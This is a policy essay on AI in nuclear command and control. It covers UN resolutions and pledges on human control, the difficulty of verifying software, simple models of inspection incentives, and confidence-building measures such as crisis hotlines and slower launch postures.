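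Three countries that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. Speaking for all three in *Explanation of vote* (2025), France reaffirmed their promise but objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI.

The complaint has some basis. The Assembly mentioned benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not that AI could reduce false alarms. Countries with no nuclear weapons to protect made similar points, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have explained how AI might help prevent nuclear war. It also thought one paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. Still, a missing paragraph about benefits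 seems a better reason to abstain, as Japan did, than to vote against.

The American objection went further than the British and French ones. The Assembly also passed a general resolution on military AI that day, by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed it, but Britain and France did not. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared that the general resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The Association connects this to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for dominance in AI. If that is right, rivalry has made Washington less willing to accept even non-binding rules, but this doesn't show that rivalry has sped up the adoption of AI in nuclear command.

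Mexico had already weakened the text to attract support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back".

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published in April 2026 by the Indian think tank ORF, described the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

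That divide also appeared in preparations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference. Su and colleagues describe papers in which groups of states without nuclear weapons raised concerns that went well beyond the launch decision. One group, which included Austria, warned of errors and "fast-tracked escalation". Another, the Stockholm Initiative, was concerned about design flaws, biased data and how AI might interact with regional conflicts. The statement by Biden and Xi doesn't address most of these risks.

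In July 2026, Nobel laureates held an assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Kimball told them that the speed of AI could endanger human oversight of both nuclear plans and the decisions based on them, according to his prepared remarks, published by the Arms Control Association. A president who chooses from a list of nuclear options has limited control if nobody properly checked how software helped to write it.

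In the latest appeal, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 countries that have signed the treaty attended, as did 46 observers.

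### What a human in control still depends on

Suppose software combines the readings from satellites and radars, reports high confidence in an attack and ranks three strike plans above the others. The president has seven minutes, picks one of the three and gives the code. A person made the decision, so the 2024 statement has been honoured. Whether the 2022 promise has also been kept depends on what the officers in the warning centre did. They were clearly involved in informing the decision if they examined the readings themselves, but governments could dispute this if the officers only passed on the software's conclusion.

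Diplomats use several terms for the human role without agreeing on their meaning. A system with a human "in the loop" needs that person's approval to act, while a system with a human "on the loop" acts on its own unless the person stops it. Some governments treat both as human control, but only the second system will act if the person doesn't respond.

Su and colleagues report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems. The American definition includes the whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. China and the United States could therefore sign the same pledge on human control of these systems and expect it to cover different equipment.

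UN discussions of autonomous conventional weapons have produced a more useful way to think about control, as a set of abilities. According to a UN summary from 2024, the person needs enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit what the system may do, change its mission and switch it off. In nuclear command, the human in the loop would have authority but not much control if, for example, the president could not find out within a minute or two that the whole warning rested on one satellite, or if officers could not turn off the software and still read the raw data.

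*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Institute for Security and Technology for the US State Department, describes a tabletop exercise in which experts played through a crisis with imaginary AI tools. The players trusted human advisers more than the software, which is some evidence against the fear that leaders will simply follow AI recommendations. They were fairly comfortable with a program for reducing casualties, but a program that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial.

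This distrust is the opposite of automation bias, but it is only mildly reassuring. The players knew that the exercise was about AI, which probably made them wary, and people had much less experience with language models then. Wehsener and colleagues think that familiarity may eventually overcome the distrust. The players were also willing to leave the software running during the crisis to measure its accuracy, and an adviser under pressure might start to rely on a program that was only meant to be tested.

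One of the technical experts distinguished between using software to suggest a possibility for people to investigate and using it to confirm a suspicion they already have. Pledges of human control could adopt this distinction. In the first use, an officer treats "this may be an attack" as an idea that still needs evidence, while in the second the officer treats the output as the evidence. The same program can be used both ways, so a rule about which programs are acceptable would not distinguish between the two uses.

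### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has mostly dealt with physical objects. A missile silo takes months to build and is visible from space, and an inspector's count of missiles will probably still be about right the next day. Inspecting software gives no such assurance, because a state could show inspectors a version that requires an officer's approval and install another one that night. It could also keep both versions on the same computer and switch between them with a setting, much as Khalin says Russia can switch between "automated" and "automatic" retaliation, or keep copies in bunkers that inspectors don't know about.

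Closer inspection could also expose a warning system's weaknesses. With a full copy of a rival's warning software, a state could privately test disguised missile signatures until it found one that the software failed to detect. It could also look for a pattern that caused a false alarm, or learn which communication links mattered most. A state that keeps its pledge therefore has as much reason to refuse inspectors as one that breaks it.

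Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control generally. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to establish what weapons the government had could also expose it to attack.

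A simplified version of the argument needs only two conditions. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of catching it is d, cheating doesn't pay as long as

d × L ≥ (1 − d) × G

which means that d must be at least G / (G + L). When the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching a violation. The other condition is that the military harm from being inspected must be smaller than B, the benefit of the agreement. Arms control is possible only if some form of inspection meets both conditions. With invented figures, the difference between missiles and software might look like this:

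| What a rival can examine | Chance of catching a violation | Harm to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from satellites | 90% | 1 |
| A written description of the software | 5% | 1 |
| Results of agreed tests | 20% | 4 |
| A full copy of the software | 60% | 30 |

If inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detecting a violation and the agreement is worth 10 units to each state, counting silos is an adequate check. No method of inspecting the software is adequate, because any method the states would accept has less than a 50% chance of detecting a violation. Giving inspectors a full copy of the software would be too intrusive for the states to accept, and even that would give only a 60% chance in this example, since a state might later install different software.

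States can make an agreement possible either by finding inspections that reveal more about compliance and less about weaknesses, or by making cheating less attractive so that weaker inspections are enough. Wehsener and colleagues discuss an example of the first approach, zero-knowledge methods, which are cryptographic techniques that let one party prove a statement about data without showing the data. A state might use them to prove that its secret program had passed an agreed test. But the proof would not establish that the warning centre was running the same program, or that officers paid any attention to it.

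They also discuss tracking purchases of computing power, which they consider the easiest AI-related technology for states to verify. Such tracking suits agreements about the largest AI models better than agreements about nuclear command. A program that classifies radar tracks needs far less computing power than a leading language model, and a military could probably run it on machines it already owns.

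A promise never to launch automatically may be easier to check than a promise about how AI is used for advice, because an adviser's habit of trusting a chatbot gives inspectors no physical object to inspect. If a launch order can leave a command post only when two officers turn keys, inspectors could examine the keys and the wiring without seeing any software. They could still miss a hidden bypass, and few states would want foreigners in the command post.

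### Why governments put off making rules

Agreements face obstacles besides verification. Wehsener and colleagues think governments are unlikely to negotiate seriously while they remain unsure how AI will help or harm them. It is also unclear whether an agreement should limit the technology itself or particular uses of it.

A sensible government might put off accepting a permanent ban on a new kind of warning software even if it thinks the software is as likely to harm its security as to help. Suppose it thinks the software is equally likely to raise its security by 10 points or lower it by 10. If it accepts the ban now, it gains 0. If it waits, studies the software and adopts it only if it turns out to be useful, it can expect an average gain of 5.

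In the example, the government can learn the answer safely. In practice, there is no record of real attacks to test the software against, so a government might discover the harm only after installing the system. Waiting also looks worse if a rival would use the delay to do something dangerous.

Limits will also be hard to agree on once governments know how useful the software is. They hardly need a treaty to make them drop software that has proved useless to everyone, and they will not want one for software that helps everyone and threatens nobody. A treaty would be most valuable for software that helps one state at another's expense, such as a program that finds mobile missile launchers, but by then the state with the better program has little reason to give it up. The best time to agree on limits is therefore before anyone knows who will be ahead, although that is also when governments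 find it hardest to say what the limits should be.

### What each proposal would reveal

Because a full treaty looks difficult, most proposals are for confidence-building measures, smaller steps that help rivals understand each other or avoid accidents. Wehsener and colleagues divide them into four groups: limits on the use of AI, standards for safety and responsible use, shared education and knowledge, and better communication. They rank versions of these measures by how much effort and international cooperation they need, from a public statement by one official to an agreement among many states. On testing, for example, an American official might promise that the country will follow its own standards, or many countries might agree on common standards and let inspectors verify compliance.

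The scales don't rank measures by how much good they would do, and the easiest ones may achieve very little. The table applies the same idea to six common proposals.

| Proposal | Easy version | Hard version | What a rival would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | One state says what it means by human control | All nine agree on a list of tasks for humans | Which tasks each state says it reserves for people | Whether it really does |
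| Test standards | A state publishes its own standard | A joint standard with inspections | How carefully a state says it tests | The software and, in the easy version, its scores |
| Exchanges on failures | Experts discuss old accidents | Governments report current faults | Which kinds of error to expect | Unreported weaknesses |
| Barriers against AI-triggered escalation | A state keeps some autonomous systems out of a disputed area | Rivals agree on joint limits | Where machines may not act alone | How they behave elsewhere |
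| Crisis links | Officials use an existing hotline more | A secure network among all nuclear states | What the other government says is happening | Whether that is true |
| Slower launch postures | A state adds a check before launch | Warheads stored apart from missiles, with inspections | That the state can't fire within minutes | Nearly everything about its software |

Shared definitions would take little effort and would make the existing pledges less ambiguous. Governments could start from features that researchers cited by Su and colleagues have found in all nuclear-armed states, including high-level deliberation, information from both people and computers, and an explicit decision to use the weapons. Negotiators could go through these stages and ask what a person must do at each. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the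 broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Definitions would not stop a state from lying, but they would make it harder for a state to break a promise and claim it had meant something else.

Published test standards offer a better balance between transparency and security. Technical experts in Wehsener and colleagues' study thought that states could agree on how to test AI without revealing secret methods. For instance, a state might say that operators must catch a certain share of planted errors before a system enters service, without saying which errors they missed. An enemy who reads the standard may notice a condition that nobody tests, but friendly experts could notice it too.

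The scientists and engineers consulted for that study also expected governments in a race to cut their testing short, and some feared that adversaries would skip parts of it. These are informed guesses, not evidence that any government has done so. A published standard might help, because officials who wanted to skip a step would have to break a public commitment.

Sharing information about failures could be very useful, but states have strong reasons to share only what is out of date. Engineers have learned a lot from the false alarms of the Cold War, and states can discuss them with little risk because the equipment is old. A rival would learn more from a fault in a current warning system, including how to attack it. Wehsener and colleagues suggest a model from cyber security, in which organisations pool information about weaknesses. Nuclear rivals could start with faults in commercial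 language models, since several of them may be using such models in some form and their own researchers could reproduce the faults.

Barriers against AI-triggered escalation are meant to prevent a "flash war", a term derived from flash crashes, in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. Military programs on two sides might similarly turn a minor incident into a series of alerts and counter-alerts. A simple barrier would be a rule that no AI assessment can raise the readiness of nuclear forces until a person has confirmed the assessment from separate evidence. A state could adopt such a rule secretly. Announcing it would reassure a rival but might also reveal to an attacker how to gain time. China would face the same difficulty if it disclosed how it confirms a warning.

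Crisis links reveal almost nothing about weapons or software, which makes them comparatively easy to accept. They would be most useful after an ambiguous event, such as an unexpected missile launch or a warning that only one sensor supports. A plausible explanation gives a leader at least one more reason to wait, even though a government can lie over a hotline. Convincing fake voices and videos make it more important to prove who is speaking. Links can help only if someone has time to use them, so they would be much less useful in a surprise attack than in a slow crisis.

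Slower launch postures would probably reduce the danger from faulty AI more than the other five proposals, because they allow more time to discover that an alarm is false. Storage sites and missiles are physical objects, so a rival could check some of these changes without inspecting any code. But a state that slows its launch posture accepts real military risk, especially if it relies on silos. Su and colleagues find that states able to launch on warning seem to be holding on to that option more firmly, but the researchers hope that shared worry about AI errors could give governments a reason to discuss it.

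Disclosure would not always calm a rival because, as in the model of competing states, it can reveal that the two are closely matched. It is therefore safest to disclose procedures and safeguards, and riskiest to disclose how well a program finds the other side's weapons.

### Are unverified pledges worth anything?

Sceptics can make a strong case that the pledges required no sacrifice, since no public evidence suggests that the American, British, French or Chinese leadership wanted to hand the launch decision to a computer. When the General Assembly asked for published policies that would make the promise more concrete, none of the four states voted in favour. A leader who secretly wanted automated launch could also sign a pledge to hide that intention.

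How much a pledge should reassure a rival depends on how likely a dishonest state would be to sign it. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will never automate launch, and that every honest state would sign. If every dishonest state would sign too, the rival's signature leaves the estimate at 80%. If only half of the dishonest states would sign, the signature raises it to 89%. At present almost any state could sign without giving anything up, so the effect is probably close to zero. A pledge that required changes to equipment, or that a legislature made law, would be better evidence because it would be harder to fake.

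A state that keeps people in charge of its own nuclear weapons mainly protects itself. This greatly weakens the objection that a democracy with a free press and a suspicious legislature may feel bound by its pledge while a secretive rival ignores the same one. The objection would be serious for a treaty that limited a useful weapon.

Suppose each of two rivals has a 1% chance over some period of starting a war because of a false alarm, independently of the other. The combined risk is 1.99%. If one of them improves its checks and cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the combined risk falls to 1.10%, a reduction of 0.89 percentage points. If the rival is reckless and has a 5% risk, the same improvement reduces the combined risk from 5.95% to 5.10%, or by 0.86 points. The careful state can therefore know, without inspecting its rival's systems, that better checks will reduce the combined risk by almost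 the same amount in either case.

This reply is most convincing for safeguards that require money or effort but don't weaken retaliation, such as better tests, training for operators, and displays that keep satellite and radar readings separate. It is less convincing for safeguards that delay a launch decision. A state with vulnerable silos might lose many of its missiles while an officer looked for confirmation, and a rival that knew about the delay might be more tempted to strike. The state could protect itself by putting more of its force on submarines or mobile launchers, but this would take years.

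Governments could therefore adopt many of the most useful safeguards now and save their negotiating effort for the cases where a rival's behaviour matters most. The clearest case is software that finds hidden missiles. A state can't protect itself from this software by testing its own programs more carefully, because the danger comes from the rival's program working well.
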